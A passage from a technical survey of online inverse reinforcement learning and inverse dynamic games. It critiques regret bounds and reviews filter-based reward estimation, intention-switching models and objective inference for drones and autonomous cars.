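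### Two regret theorems

Liu and Zhu handle the dependence between successive points in the trajectory by comparing the expert's state distribution at each time with a stationary distribution, which does not change over time. They assume that the gap between the two shrinks geometrically. They then analyse the algorithm as if its data came from the stationary distribution, and add the error this introduces.

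For nonlinear rewards, they measure *local regret* over all the losses so far, whereas MA-BIRDS uses a window of recent ones. Their first theorem states that, with step sizes $\alpha_t=(1-\gamma)/(\lambda\sqrt{t+1})$,

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big\lVert\frac1{t+1}\sum_{i=0}^{t}\nabla L_i(\theta_t)\Big\rVert^2\right]\le A_1(1+\log T)+\sqrt T\,\big(A_2+A_3(1+\log T)\big),$$

where $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ are constants, like $A_4$ and $A_5$ below. The second theorem covers linear rewards and ordinary regret. With step sizes $\alpha_t=(1-\gamma)/\big(\lambda(t+1)(1-\gamma^{t+1})\big)$,

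$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_t(\theta_t)\Big]-\min_\theta\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_t(\theta)\Big]\le A_4+A_5(1+\log T).$$

Both totals grow more slowly than $T$, so their averages per step go to zero. Hazan and colleagues explain that, for local regret, this would normally mean the parameters are close to a stationary point in most rounds.

(The assumption about the stationary distribution needs a repair. The paper defines that distribution as the discounted frequency of visits, but an agent's position doesn't generally converge to this. In the corridor, the policy that advances half the time eventually ends up at the goal with certainty, while the discounted frequency of being there is only 37 percent. The two agree only if the agent's starting distribution is already the long-run one. Liu and Zhu may have meant the ordinary long-run distribution, which would serve for the comparison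 step.)

### A learner that never learns

The theorems are much weaker than they look, because the losses shrink whatever the learner does. The following derivation is not in Liu and Zhu's paper, although it starts from a bound in their appendix. As long as the parameters stay within $2C/\lambda$ of the prior, each gradient satisfies

$$\lVert\nabla L_i(\theta)\rVert\le\gamma^iG,\qquad G=\frac{2C(2-\gamma)}{1-\gamma}.$$

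Adding these up gives at most $G(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=G/(1-\gamma)$, however many losses there are. The averaged gradient at time $t$ divides this sum by $t+1$. The total local regret is therefore at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{G^2}{(1-\gamma)^2(t+1)^2}\;\le\;1.65\,\frac{G^2}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

because $1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots$ is less than 1.65. This bound doesn't grow with $T$ at all. It also holds for *any* sequence of parameters in the permitted region, including one that never moves from the prior.

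The published bound is never tighter than the constant above, because the coefficient of its first term, $A_1$, is at least $2G^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, which exceeds that constant for every discount factor and trajectory length. The first theorem therefore holds even for a learner that ignores all its data.

Suppose the expert in the corridor walks straight to the goal and stays there forever, while the learner keeps the goal's weight at its prior value of zero. The learner's total local regret is about 1.74, so its average regret per step goes to zero.

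The second theorem has the same problem. With a finite set of actions, each of which has at least probability $p$ under every permitted policy, the total loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\log\frac1p+\frac{2C^2}{\lambda}\Big),$$

and the regret can't be larger, since the best fixed parameter has a loss of at least zero. (Continuous actions change the constant but not the conclusion.) The learner in the corridor that always gives each action probability 1/2 has a total loss of at most $\log2/(1-0.9)=6.9$. A logarithmic bound eventually exceeds any such constant.

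The proof contains an error in a step that would otherwise give a more informative result. The step bounds the gradient of an average loss $\bar L$ that does not shrink with time, which would imply that this gradient goes to zero on average. But it averages over the observed actions as though $\theta_t$ were independent of them, even though the learner used those same actions to choose $\theta_t$.

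A simple example shows that the conclusion can fail. An investor buys one of two shares every day, choosing the first with probability 0.8, independently of everything else. Ignoring the prior, the learner's prediction converges to the discounted fraction of days on which the investor bought the first share. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first day has a weight of 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.81, and so on. This average keeps a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points even after infinitely many days, because the effect of an unusual first week never disappears. The whole trajectory gives an estimate about as precise as 19 equally weighted days would, or about 199 with $\gamma=0.99$.

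MERIT-IRL may still learn, but the theorems would also hold for a method that doesn't, so the evidence that it learns has to come from the experiments.

A theorem of this form would be more informative without the discount. The gradients would not shrink over time, so the simple argument would give only a bound of $G^2T$, and a bound of order $\sqrt T\log T$ would improve on it. Liu and Zhu's conference slides write the loss without $\gamma^t$, but the update on the same slides is still discounted, and the published proof relies on the discount.

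A measure that gives more weight to recent actions would suit the rescuers better, since they need a reward that explains what the gunman is doing now. *Dynamic Local Regret for Non-convex Online Forecasting* (2019) proposes such a measure for forecasting, with weights that decline exponentially into the past. In the paper's toy example, the older measure of Hazan and colleagues gives a regret of 4/9 to an out-of-date policy and 40/9 to a policy with the lowest possible loss. The new measure gives them 10/9 and 0, correctly ranking the second policy as better.

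### The simulator and the prior

MERIT-IRL needs a simulator that can continue the expert's trajectory from any point. In the robot experiments, the simulator was the same environment the expert acted in, so the results don't show what happens when the simulator is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate found that inferred rewards are very sensitive to such errors.

The requirement is particularly hard to meet in the stock market. On day 140, the learner has to complete the trajectory by simulating trading for the rest of the year. The environment is built from historical prices, so these rollouts appear to use prices from days 141 to 252. A broker advising a customer in July doesn't have those prices and would need a model to predict them. Errors in that model would affect the inferred preferences.

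When several agents interact, the simulator must also predict how the other agents will respond. If the second drone gives way whenever the first one speeds up, a simulator that keeps the second drone on a fixed course will incorrectly predict the rest of the first drone's flight. The learner may then attribute the resulting error to the first drone's preferences.

The prior is easier to obtain in some applications than in others. A brokerage might have records of thousands of customers trading in the same market, but rescuers are unlikely to have many complete trajectories of gunmen in the same building. Liu and Zhu don't explain where the prior for the gunman experiment came from. They also didn't test an expert outside the range of the related tasks, such as a robot with a target speed of 5. That test would be useful because the prior would bias the learner towards the wrong answer.

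MERIT-IRL may learn the wrong reward even when it imitates the expert well. Liu and Zhu acknowledge this and leave for future work the question of when the reward can be identified from an unfinished trajectory. They also warn that the method could reveal an investor's private preferences to a malicious observer, and advise investors to keep their trading data secure.

The discount also makes it hard to detect when the expert changes its goal. With $\gamma=0.9$, all the actions after the first 20 together have only 12 percent of the total weight, so the learner would have trouble inferring the new destination of a drone that turned round at step 20. Recursive filters, which update a running estimate instead of refitting the whole prefix, can give the latest action more influence.

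## Updating after every action, and goals that change midway

A filter keeps an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. It updates both after each observation, which it can then discard. Engineers have long used the Kalman filter to track moving objects, and the same equations can track a drone's goal.

Suppose that each step of a flight gives the learner one noisy reading $y_t$ of the goal's position, with noise variance $R$. The filter computes

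$$K_t=\frac{P_{t-1}+Q}{P_{t-1}+Q+R},\qquad\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+K_t\,(y_t-\theta_{t-1}),\qquad P_t=(1-K_t)(P_{t-1}+Q).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the estimate and $P_t$ is its variance. The *gain* $K_t$ is the fraction of the gap between the reading and the estimate that the filter closes. $Q$ measures how much the learner expects the goal to drift in one step. If $Q=0$ and the first guess is vague, the gain falls as $1/t$, and the estimate is a plain average of all the readings. If $Q$ is positive, the gain settles at a constant $K$, and the weight of an old reading is multiplied by $1-K$ at every step.

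### How quickly to forget

Let the noise have a standard deviation of 1 metre, and let the goal jump by 4 metres after 100 steps.

| Gain | Typical error while the goal stays put | Steps after the jump until the average error is 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 m | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 m | 20 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 m | 103 |
| $1/t$ | 0.10 m at step 100 | 700 |

Forgetting old readings faster helps the estimate follow a jump in the goal, but it also leaves more noise in the estimate. A *shifting window* like the one in MA-BIRDS has the same trade-off. A window of 19 readings gives an estimate as noisy as a gain of 0.1 does, but 19 steps after the goal changes, the window no longer contains any readings from the old goal.

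*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses a constant step size so that its estimate can follow a reward that changes abruptly, whereas MERIT-IRL's step size shrinks over time. The drawback of a constant step size is that the estimate never settles, even if the goal stays the same. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) makes the same trade-off in a safety controller for vehicles, where old evidence loses 1 to 3 percent of its weight per step.

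### A filter for a reward network

The weights of a reward network can't be measured, so *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Potter and colleagues, 2025) applies the filter's algebra to a loss. Its method, RDIRL, assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to $e^{-c_\theta}$, where the cost $c_\theta$ is the negative of the reward. The negative log-likelihood then contains the logarithm of a sum over simulated samples. Because this logarithm doesn't split into a separate term for each sample, the learner can't process the samples one at a time.

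Ghanem and colleagues replace it with a sum of logarithms plus a constant, which gives an upper bound on the loss. Dropping the constants and adding a penalty on large changes leaves

$$\sum_i\big[c_\theta(x_i)-c_\theta(\tilde x_i)\big]+\frac12\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{i-1})^\top Q^{-1}(\theta_i-\theta_{i-1}),$$

where $x_i$ is the expert's state-action pair at step $i$ and $\tilde x_i$ comes from the learner's own simulated policy. Each observation now adds one term, and a single Newton step on the newest term gives the update:

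$$P_i=\Big[(P_{i-1}+Q)^{-1}+\nabla^2c_\theta(x_i)-\nabla^2c_\theta(\tilde x_i)\Big]^{-1},$$

$$\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}-P_i\big[\nabla c_\theta(x_i)-\nabla c_\theta(\tilde x_i)\big].$$

The second line again has the form observed minus expected, with the matrix $P_i$ as the step size. After the update, the learner can discard $x_i$. It then improves its policy under the new cost and waits for the next observation.

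The bound can exceed the true loss by as much as 8.6 if the logarithms in the sum differ by up to 10. It is also linear in the cost, so if a cost already separates the expert from the simulation, multiplying it by ten makes it appear ten times better. Only the penalty on large changes and the changing policy limit the cost's scale.

Ghanem and colleagues' other description of $P_i$, as an adaptive step size, fits better than comparing it to the uncertainty in a Kalman filter, where every reading makes $P$ smaller. If the cost is linear in $\theta$, both second derivatives are zero and $P_i=P_0+iQ$. With the paper's settings, $P_0=0.01$ and $Q=0.0001$ (times the identity matrix), $P_i$ triples over 200 observations, however informative they are. With a neural network, the difference between the second derivatives can have either sign.

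They tested RDIRL on standard control tasks, with one expert trajectory of 150 or 200 steps for each. The learner saw only the expert's states. The five baselines updated their rewards in batches at the end of each episode. These scores are returns as a fraction of the expert's, averaged over all training episodes, so they reward fast learning as well as a good final result:

| | RDIRL | Best baseline |
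|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| MountainCar | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.50 | −0.23 |
| Hopper | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Part of the gain on HalfCheetah may come from updating more often rather than from the filter. When Ghanem and colleagues made four of the baselines update after every observation, those baselines scored between 0.01 and 0.14, up from between −0.54 and −0.23, although the results varied a lot between runs. On CartPole, the same change made those baselines worse.

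In a more adversarial test, a radar chases a moving target, and the target learns the radar's reward. A simulated radar that followed the reward learned by RDIRL collected 925 points of the true reward on average, compared with 423 for the best of three baselines. This shows that the target could imitate the radar, but the experiment didn't test whether it could also escape more often.

RDIRL updates during a trajectory, but in these experiments it usually needed many passes through the same recording, which was replayed in every episode. It converged in one pass only on CartPole. It was also slow, taking about 30 seconds per CartPole episode on a data-centre GPU, or 0.2 seconds per step, while the simulated steps are 0.02 seconds apart. The matrix $P$ also limits the size of the network, because with 5,000 weights it would have 25 million entries. Ghanem and colleagues used hidden layers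 of 16 units and suggest approximating the second derivatives for larger networks.

### The goal as a parameter

Filtering is easier when the learner already knows most of the expert's objective. Zhao and Molloy (2024), in *Extended Kalman Filtering for Recursive Online Discrete-Time Inverse Optimal Control*, treat the expert's observed position as a noisy reading of a known function of a few unknown parameters. The function solves the expert's control problem with given parameters and returns where the expert would be now. An earlier method, *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (2020), also avoided storing the trajectory, but Zhao and Molloy report that it performs poorly with even a little measurement noise.

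Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning*, make the goal itself one of the parameters and allow it to change during the flight. Their drone minimises a weighted sum of the effort it spends and its squared distance from the goal at a known final time $T$. The learner estimates the goal together with the weights and physical quantities such as the drone's mass. At each step it does the following:

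1. It takes the drone's observed state from $T_m$ steps ago and solves the control problem from there to time $T$, using its current estimates.
2. It compares the predicted present state with the observed one.
3. It calculates how much a small change in each parameter would have moved the prediction.
4. It updates the estimates and their uncertainty with the filter.

The derivatives in step 3 come from *Pontryagin Differentiable Programming* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019). An optimal trajectory satisfies a set of equations known as Pontryagin's principle. If the goal moves slightly, the new optimal trajectory must satisfy them too, so differentiating the equations gives linear conditions on how the trajectory shifts. One backward and one forward pass through the trajectory solve these conditions.

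A drone in a straight corridor shows the window's effect. It starts at 0 and must reach 10 metres at step 100. To save effort, it flies at constant speed, so it is at 5 metres by step 50. Its goal then switches to −10 metres, and it turns round. The table below gives the filter's estimate of the goal under three schemes, with noiseless observations and a very vague first guess. The last scheme also reduces the weight of all past evidence by 10 percent per step.

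| Step | Drone's position | Predict from the start | Predict from ten steps back | Ten steps back, with fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 2 | 8.3 | 6.0 | −0.4 |
| 80 | −4 | 2.5 | −3.0 | −9.5 |
| 100 | −10 | −2.6 | −8.2 | −10.0 |

When the drone's goal changes midway, a learner that assumes a fixed goal and predicts from the start infers a compromise between the old and new goals. It predicts that the drone will stop at points that were never its destination, and the estimate is still off by more than 7 metres when the drone arrives.

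The ten-step window removes the old goal from the prediction, because by step 60 the drone has flown the whole window towards the new one. But the old goal still affects the estimate and its uncertainty, because Zhou and colleagues set the drift term $Q$ to zero, so past evidence never fades. Their filter comes from *Online Control-Informed Learning* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which leaves out $Q$ because its parameters are constant. Its convergence proof also assumes constant parameters. But Zhao and Molloy's error bound requires $Q$ to stay above zero even for a constant parameter. The corridor case suggests that a window with a positive $Q$ would work better than a window alone.

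Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor. When the goal switched two or three times, the prediction error jumped at each switch and then fell rapidly, whereas the version without a window failed to converge. They also ran 100 random cases for each of several intervals between switches. The window reduced the average error at every interval, but neither version became accurate when the switches were close together.

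An update took 60 milliseconds on average, with 150 milliseconds between observations. In a test with a real drone, the average was 92.3 milliseconds and a new measurement arrived every 100, which left little room for slower updates. Very little of the time goes into the filter. In Liang and colleagues' timings for a quadrotor, an update took 82 milliseconds, of which the derivatives took 22 and the filter less than 0.1. Most of the rest went into solving the control problem.

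The real drone kept a single goal and flew around a no-fly zone. After 35 steps, the learner had inferred the general direction but not the goal or the detour. By step 60, as the drone began its second turn, the estimate was in the correct area, and it then converged. This test shows that the method can update its estimate fast enough during a real flight, but the evidence on changing goals comes from simulation.

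This method depends heavily on knowing the final time. MERIT-IRL couldn't infer a drone's intended distance from its direction. Here, the learner can infer it from the drone's speed and the final time, since a drone that has covered 1 metre in 10 steps and must arrive at step 100 is heading for a goal 10 metres from its start. If the final time is wrongly set to 200 steps, the learner infers a goal 20 metres away. Liang and colleagues warn that a poor first guess can also make the filter diverge.

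### Several rewards in one trajectory

An agent's goal can change in ways other than switching destinations. A mouse in a maze may look for water, go home or explore, and each aim needs its own reward. If the reward could change freely at every step, it could explain any behavior, because for any action there is a reward that makes it optimal at that step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by favoring explanations in which the reward seldom changes.

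Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, allow a fixed number $K$ of rewards, which they call intentions. Their model, PRISM, uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, to give each intention $k$ a weight $f_k$ at every step. They fit it by expectation-maximisation, as MOCI does, but assign intentions to single steps and not to whole trajectories:

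1. For each step, compute the probability that each intention produced the action, which is proportional to $f_k\,\pi_k(a\mid s)$. If the network gives "water" 0.7 and "home" 0.3, but the action has probability 0.1 under the water policy and 0.6 under the home policy, then "home" gets $0.18/(0.07+0.18)=0.72$.
2. Train the network to predict these probabilities, with an optional penalty on frequent switching.
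3. Refit each reward, using the same probabilities as weights. With known transitions and a finite set of states, a least-squares formula does this directly.

A gridworld with a known answer shows what happens with one reward instead of two. The simulated expert heads for a goal but may give up and head for the opposite corner, and the chance of giving up rises each time it hits a barrier. These are the average errors in the value of each state:

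| | Heading for the goal | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two rewards | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| One reward, same least-squares method | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| One reward, maximum causal entropy | 5.32 | 6.67 |

One of the fixed-reward methods recovered the first purpose but largely missed the second, and the other did poorly on both. Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both purposes, but in their table the single least-squares reward has a lower error for the first. PRISM's improvement on the second is about 17 percent.

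Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to 238 trajectories of thirsty mice in a 127-node maze. With $K=3$, it found one reward that led to the water, one that led back to the entrance and a diffuse one that looked like exploration. On recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control, it found four phases, which they name approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle. These labels are plausible, but nobody can check the ones for the mice against the animals' true intentions.

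PRISM also predicted held-out mouse behaviour better than the previous best method, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 per step against −0.73, but the comparison may be unfair. The network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. If the score uses the network's weights for the same step, as the model's formulas imply, the network is helping to predict an action it has already been given. For an animal that turns left or right at random, no real forecast can average better than −0.69. But a model with two intentions, one that goes left 90 percent of the time and one that goes right 90 percent of the time, could score −0.11 if it used the turn itself to choose the intention. This might also explain why the score kept improving as Sheng and colleagues added intentions, even after the extra ones had stopped making sense.

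PRISM can't learn during a trajectory. It needs complete recordings, and it goes through those of the mice about 140 times, which takes five minutes. Once it has learned the rewards, the recurrent network needs only the steps so far, so in principle it could label a new trajectory as it unfolds. Sheng and colleagues leave real-time use to future work. In preliminary tests, a variant better suited to real-time use fitted the data about equally well but gave rewards that were harder to interpret. Even in real time, the model could only assign intentions it had already learned, so it would label a mouse's new aim as whichever of those fitted best.

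## Estimating other players' objectives during a game

A driver on a main road has to decide whether to slow down for a car merging from the slip road. The decision depends on what the merging car will do, which in turn depends on what the driver does. An *inverse dynamic game* estimates the players' objectives together by looking for those whose equilibrium best explains the movements so far. The observer may be an outsider, such as a traffic authority, or one of the players, such as a robot car that has to merge while still learning about the traffic.

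### Fitting an equilibrium to partial observations

Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, write the problem as

$$\max_{\theta,x,u,\lambda}\;p(y\mid x,u)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad G(x,u,\lambda;\theta)=0.$$

Here $y$ is the noisy record, $x$ contains the true positions and speeds of all the players, $u$ contains their controls, such as acceleration and steering, and $\theta$ contains the unknown parameters of their costs. The constraint $G=0$ collects the equilibrium conditions that the cars obey the laws of motion and that no player can lower its own cost by slightly changing its controls. The multipliers $\lambda$ measure how much a small change in each state would change each player's cost. With Gaussian noise, the observer looks for the equilibrium closest to the record in the least-squares sense.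 The weights need a lower limit above zero to exclude the trivial solution in which every cost is zero.

Earlier methods substituted the recorded states and controls into $G$ and chose $\theta$ and $\lambda$ to minimize the *residual*, the distance of $G$ from zero. If the costs are weighted sums of known features, this is an easy linear problem. But evaluating the equations requires every speed and acceleration, and estimates of these from positions can be unreliable. If positions are accurate to 10 centimetres and are recorded ten times a second, an acceleration calculated from three successive positions has a typical error of 24 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of free fall. Smoothing the record first helps, but ordinary smoothing ignores how the players respond to each other.

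Peters and colleagues treat $x$ and $u$ as unknowns, so the equilibrium conditions help estimate what the sensors missed, but this makes the problem non-convex because $\theta$ now multiplies unknown states. They compared the two approaches on 880 noisy recordings of two simulated cars avoiding each other. In 104 cases, the residual method inferred costs for which they could not compute an equilibrium. This rose to 218 cases when the recordings left out the speeds. Their own method had no such failures.

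For a game still in progress, Peters and colleagues fit only the observations so far but impose the equilibrium conditions up to the end of the game. This serves the same purpose as the simulated suffix in MERIT-IRL. In one run, a car turned left early to avoid meeting another car later. The residual method treats the latest observation as the end of the game, so it could fit the turn only with an extreme penalty for being near other cars, and it predicted that the two cars would move apart quickly. Once the model included the later encounter, a modest penalty was enough to fit the turn. After seeing 5 steps of a 25-step game, the joint method predicted the next ten steps better than the residual method did after seeing 15.

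Traffic has no final step, so Peters and colleagues also use a moving window. In a simulation of five cars on a highway, the window covered the last 5 seconds of observations and the next 10 seconds of predictions.

### One cycle at a merge

*LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) puts an estimator of other drivers' objectives inside a robot car's planner. The estimator is an *unscented Kalman filter*, which needs no derivatives. It solves the game for a few guesses about those objectives, then moves its estimate towards the guesses that best predicted how the drivers moved.

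A simplified merge shows one cycle. The robot wants to enter ahead of a car on the main road, but the gap between them is $s=8$ metres too short. Both drivers prefer the same speed. For the next second, each chooses how far to depart from that speed, and pays the square of the departure plus a weight times the square of whatever shortfall remains. The robot's weight is 0.5 and the other driver's weight $\theta$ is unknown. At equilibrium the other car slows down by

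$$\frac{\theta s}{1+0.5+\theta}\ \text{metres per second}.$$

The robot starts with an estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

1. The filter picks three guesses, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.
2. It solves the game for each. The predicted slowdowns are 0.94, 2.00 and 2.78 m/s, with an average of 1.95 after giving most weight to the middle guess.
3. The robot plans with the middle guess and drives 2 m/s above its preferred speed.
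4. The other car slows by only 0.9 m/s.
5. If the speed sensor has a typical error of 0.3 m/s, the filter lowers its estimate to 0.24 and the standard deviation to 0.09.
6. The shortfall is now $8-2-0.9=5.1$ metres, and the robot plans again. It will drive 1.46 m/s above its preferred speed, compared with 1.28 under the old estimate, because it expects less help.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues' system uses realistic car dynamics and estimates three unknowns for each driver: preferred speed, preferred lane, and a weight on keeping away from other cars, which they call aggressiveness. Over 12 seconds of simulated driving, the error in preferred speed fell by a factor of 100 and the error in preferred lane by a factor of 20, but the error in aggressiveness only halved. Predictions of where cars would go in the next 3 seconds were off by about 4 metres at first, but within about a second they were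 nearly as good as those of a planner that knew the true objectives. Assuming that every car continues in a straight line was almost as accurate for overtaking, but clearly worse for merging.

Aggressiveness is hard to learn because it has no effect while the cars are far apart. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that this difficulty isn't crucial, since the parameter becomes observable as soon as it matters. That is true for predicting the next moment, but a robot deciding whether to begin a merge would benefit from predicting how the other driver will behave when the cars are close.

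The robot can at least allow for its uncertainty. LUCIDGames draws an ellipse around the positions predicted from different guesses about another player's objective and keeps the robot outside it. In one demonstration, the robot slowed down while it was unclear whether a human-driven car would cut in front or yield, then sped up again once the ellipse had shrunk.

### Players who react

Both methods assume an *open-loop* equilibrium, in which each player chooses a whole sequence of controls at the start. The players can still replan at every moment, but no plan accounts for how the others will react to it. In a *feedback* equilibrium, each player has a rule for responding to the current state and knows that the others do too. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu et al., 2023) gives an example in which one player wants to lead a pursuer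 to a particular place, and the same costs produce clearly different paths under the two assumptions.

Li and colleagues infer costs under the feedback assumption by gradient descent, repeatedly approximating the game by one with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In a test with two cars, the observer never saw the speeds and lost sight of both cars for 9 of the 40 steps. The inferred costs predicted movements from new starting positions better than costs inferred with Peters and colleagues' method. The simulated drivers were playing a feedback equilibrium, so the comparison shows that the wrong assumption makes predictions worse, but not which assumption suits real drivers. The method works on recordings, and they leave online use to future work.

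Li and colleagues also prove that quite different costs can fit equally well. Their proof uses a game like this one, in which two people push a cart towards a mark in two steps. Each person's cost depends on the cart's distance from the mark and on their own effort, with effort weighted twice as heavily for the second person. If both put a weight of 1 on distance, a cart that starts 1 metre from the mark moves to 0.34 metres and then 0.14. The cart moves in exactly the same way, from any starting point, if the first person's weight is 0.5 and the second's is 2, but not for the weights in between. A gradient method may therefore end at either pair, depending on its initial weights. Li and colleagues suggest penalising large weights, which favours one of the pairs without providing any evidence for it. Observing how hard each person pushes would show which pair is correct.

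### A distribution instead of a best guess

An oncoming driver at an intersection may be about to go straight or turn left. The filter in LUCIDGames represents uncertainty about the driver's goal as a distribution with a single peak, which can fall between the two goals, where the driver does not intend to go. In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a system to sample from the *posterior*, the distribution over objectives given the observations, which may have several peaks.

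The system is a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each observation into a few numbers $z$ and a decoder reconstructs the observation from them. Jain and colleagues put a game solver inside the decoder:

1. The encoder takes the positions and headings of the last 15 steps and returns a Gaussian distribution over $z$.
2. A decoder network converts a sample of $z$ into $\theta$, which here is the other driver's goal position.
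3. The solver computes the equilibrium trajectories for that goal.
4. Training compares these with the observed trajectories and adjusts both networks.

The training objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{q(z\mid y)}\big[\log p(y\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid y)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, keeps the encoder's output close to the standard Gaussian. After training, samples from that Gaussian pass through the decoder to give a learned prior over goals. Because the decoder is nonlinear, one Gaussian peak in $z$ can turn into two clusters of goals.

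Training doesn't require labels for the drivers' true goals. The variable $z$ affects the trajectory only through the game, so $\theta$ can improve the reconstruction only by acting as a goal. Training on 560 simulated encounters took about 14 hours on a 32-core desktop. Once trained, the system can draw 1,000 samples in about 7 milliseconds without solving any games, although the robot still has to solve one to plan its own route.

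A simpler test on a single-lane road shows why a distribution is useful. Drivers of the rear car mostly want to go at about 6 or 14 m/s, but both kinds behave alike when stuck behind a front car going 3 m/s. The posterior over desired speed stayed broad and two-peaked when the front car was in the way, and narrowed to the correct speed when it wasn't.

The main test was 1,500 simulated encounters at an intersection, where the oncoming driver was equally likely to turn left or go straight. Jain and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the goals to plan for. One of them, maximum likelihood, takes the single goal that best explains the observations and ignores how common each goal is. These are the collision rates when the other driver turned left:

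| Robot plans for | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| The whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The most probable goal in the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, starting guess from the prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| A random goal from the prior, no inference | 17.83% | 7.59% |

A "collision" here means coming closer than the robot ever did when it knew the true goal, so not all of these would be crashes.

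Before the other car begins to turn, its movements are consistent with almost any goal ahead of it, so the likelihood is nearly flat and the maximum is arbitrary. In one run, the robot using maximum likelihood inferred that the other car would go straight, committed to crossing, and couldn't stop when the car turned. When the other car arrived first, maximum likelihood was hardly better than picking a goal from the prior without looking at the car.

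Planning for the most probable goal, which is also a point estimate, already lowers the rate from 17 percent to below 1, so most of the improvement doesn't come from using the whole posterior. The rates in the first column are consistent with a total of 129 encounters, in which case the top two rows differ by one encounter. The second column gives better evidence for using the whole posterior. There, robots that planned for one goal sometimes entered the intersection at the same time as the other car, and both had to brake. The robot that allowed for both possibilities was slightly too cautious when the other driver went straight.

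The test opponents' goals came from the same mixture as the training data, and every car played the game that the solver assumes. A learned prior would help less at an intersection where left turns are much rarer or much more common than in training.

### What a camera adds

A car's trajectory contains little information when the car has just appeared. Jain and colleagues therefore trained a second version that also receives a camera image, with another decoder that reconstructs the image's features from the same $z$. They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics.

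In the first experiment, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, so colour stood in for turn signals. The version with images inferred the goal as soon as the car came into view. When the other car turned left and arrived first, the collision rate was 0 percent with images and 1.57 percent without. In the second experiment, colour did not indicate the goal, but one vehicle in five was a truck, and trucks couldn't turn left because of a height limit. Among left-turning cars, the collision rate was 0.58 percent with images and 1.73 percent without.

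These differences are small, and the last pair would be consistent with 1 and 3 collisions in 173 encounters. This is unsurprising because seeing that a vehicle is a car raises the probability of a left turn only from 40 to 50 percent. The image was more useful when it ruled out a left turn. A robot that could see it was facing a truck drove straight on, while one without images steered away until the truck had passed.

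### When the players misjudge each other

In the models so far, the observer doesn't know the players' objectives, but the players know each other's. Le Cleac'h and colleagues explicitly assume this so that the robot doesn't have to "estimate the estimates" of the other drivers. The drivers in their simulations had only noisy estimates of one another's objectives, and the method still worked well. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) drops the assumption. A *level-1* observer infers only the players' objectives, while the paper's *level-2* observer also infers what each player believes the others' objectives are.

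In a level-2 game, each player solves its own version of the game, using its objective and its beliefs about the other players' objectives, and carries out its part of the solution. The observed trajectory combines these parts, which may be inconsistent with each other. With two players, there are four sets of parameters to infer instead of two, and with five players there are 25 instead of five.

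Suppose both drivers at the merge have a weight of 0.5 on the gap. The robot knows this, but the other driver believes that the robot's weight is 2 and expects it to make most of the speed change. The robot drives 2 m/s above its preferred speed, and the other car slows by $0.5\times8/(1+2+0.5)=1.14$ m/s. A level-1 observer can explain both actions exactly with weights of 0.41 for the robot and 0.24 for the other driver. Both weights are wrong, and the second makes the other driver look inconsiderate rather than mistaken about the robot. If the other driver learned the robot's true weight, they would slow by 2 m/s in the same situation, but the level-1 model would still predict 1.14 m/s.

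Khan and colleagues derive a lower bound on a level-1 observer's error in fitting data from players with mismatched beliefs, but the proof has a gap. It uses the solution that best fits all the players' actions at once, although the loss compares each player only with its own part of the solution, and the parts can be fitted separately. The perfect fit at the merge shows that a mismatch may leave no error to detect. In their simulations of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the level-1 error does grow as the players' beliefs diverge, so a mismatch can often be detected in practice.

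In the main example, two cars are side by side on a road with two 2-metre lanes. Both want to be in the middle of the same lane, where one of them already is, and they must stay 2 metres apart. When each knew the other's aim, the lane change went smoothly. In 64 simulations with various mistaken beliefs, the cars could still change lanes when the errors were moderate, though sometimes with an aggressive manoeuvre. Larger errors often left them stuck side by side. To a level-1 observer, cars stuck like this may appear to be in the lanes they want.

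Khan and colleagues then ran both observers online, using the last 1.5 seconds of noisy positions, on a run in which the cars were deadlocked at first but later got past each other. Neither observer's estimates explained the deadlock while it was happening. Both placed the drivers' targets near the middle of the road, and the level-2 observer wrongly inferred that each driver believed the other was aiming there too. All the estimates had started at the middle of the road, so they may hardly have changed.

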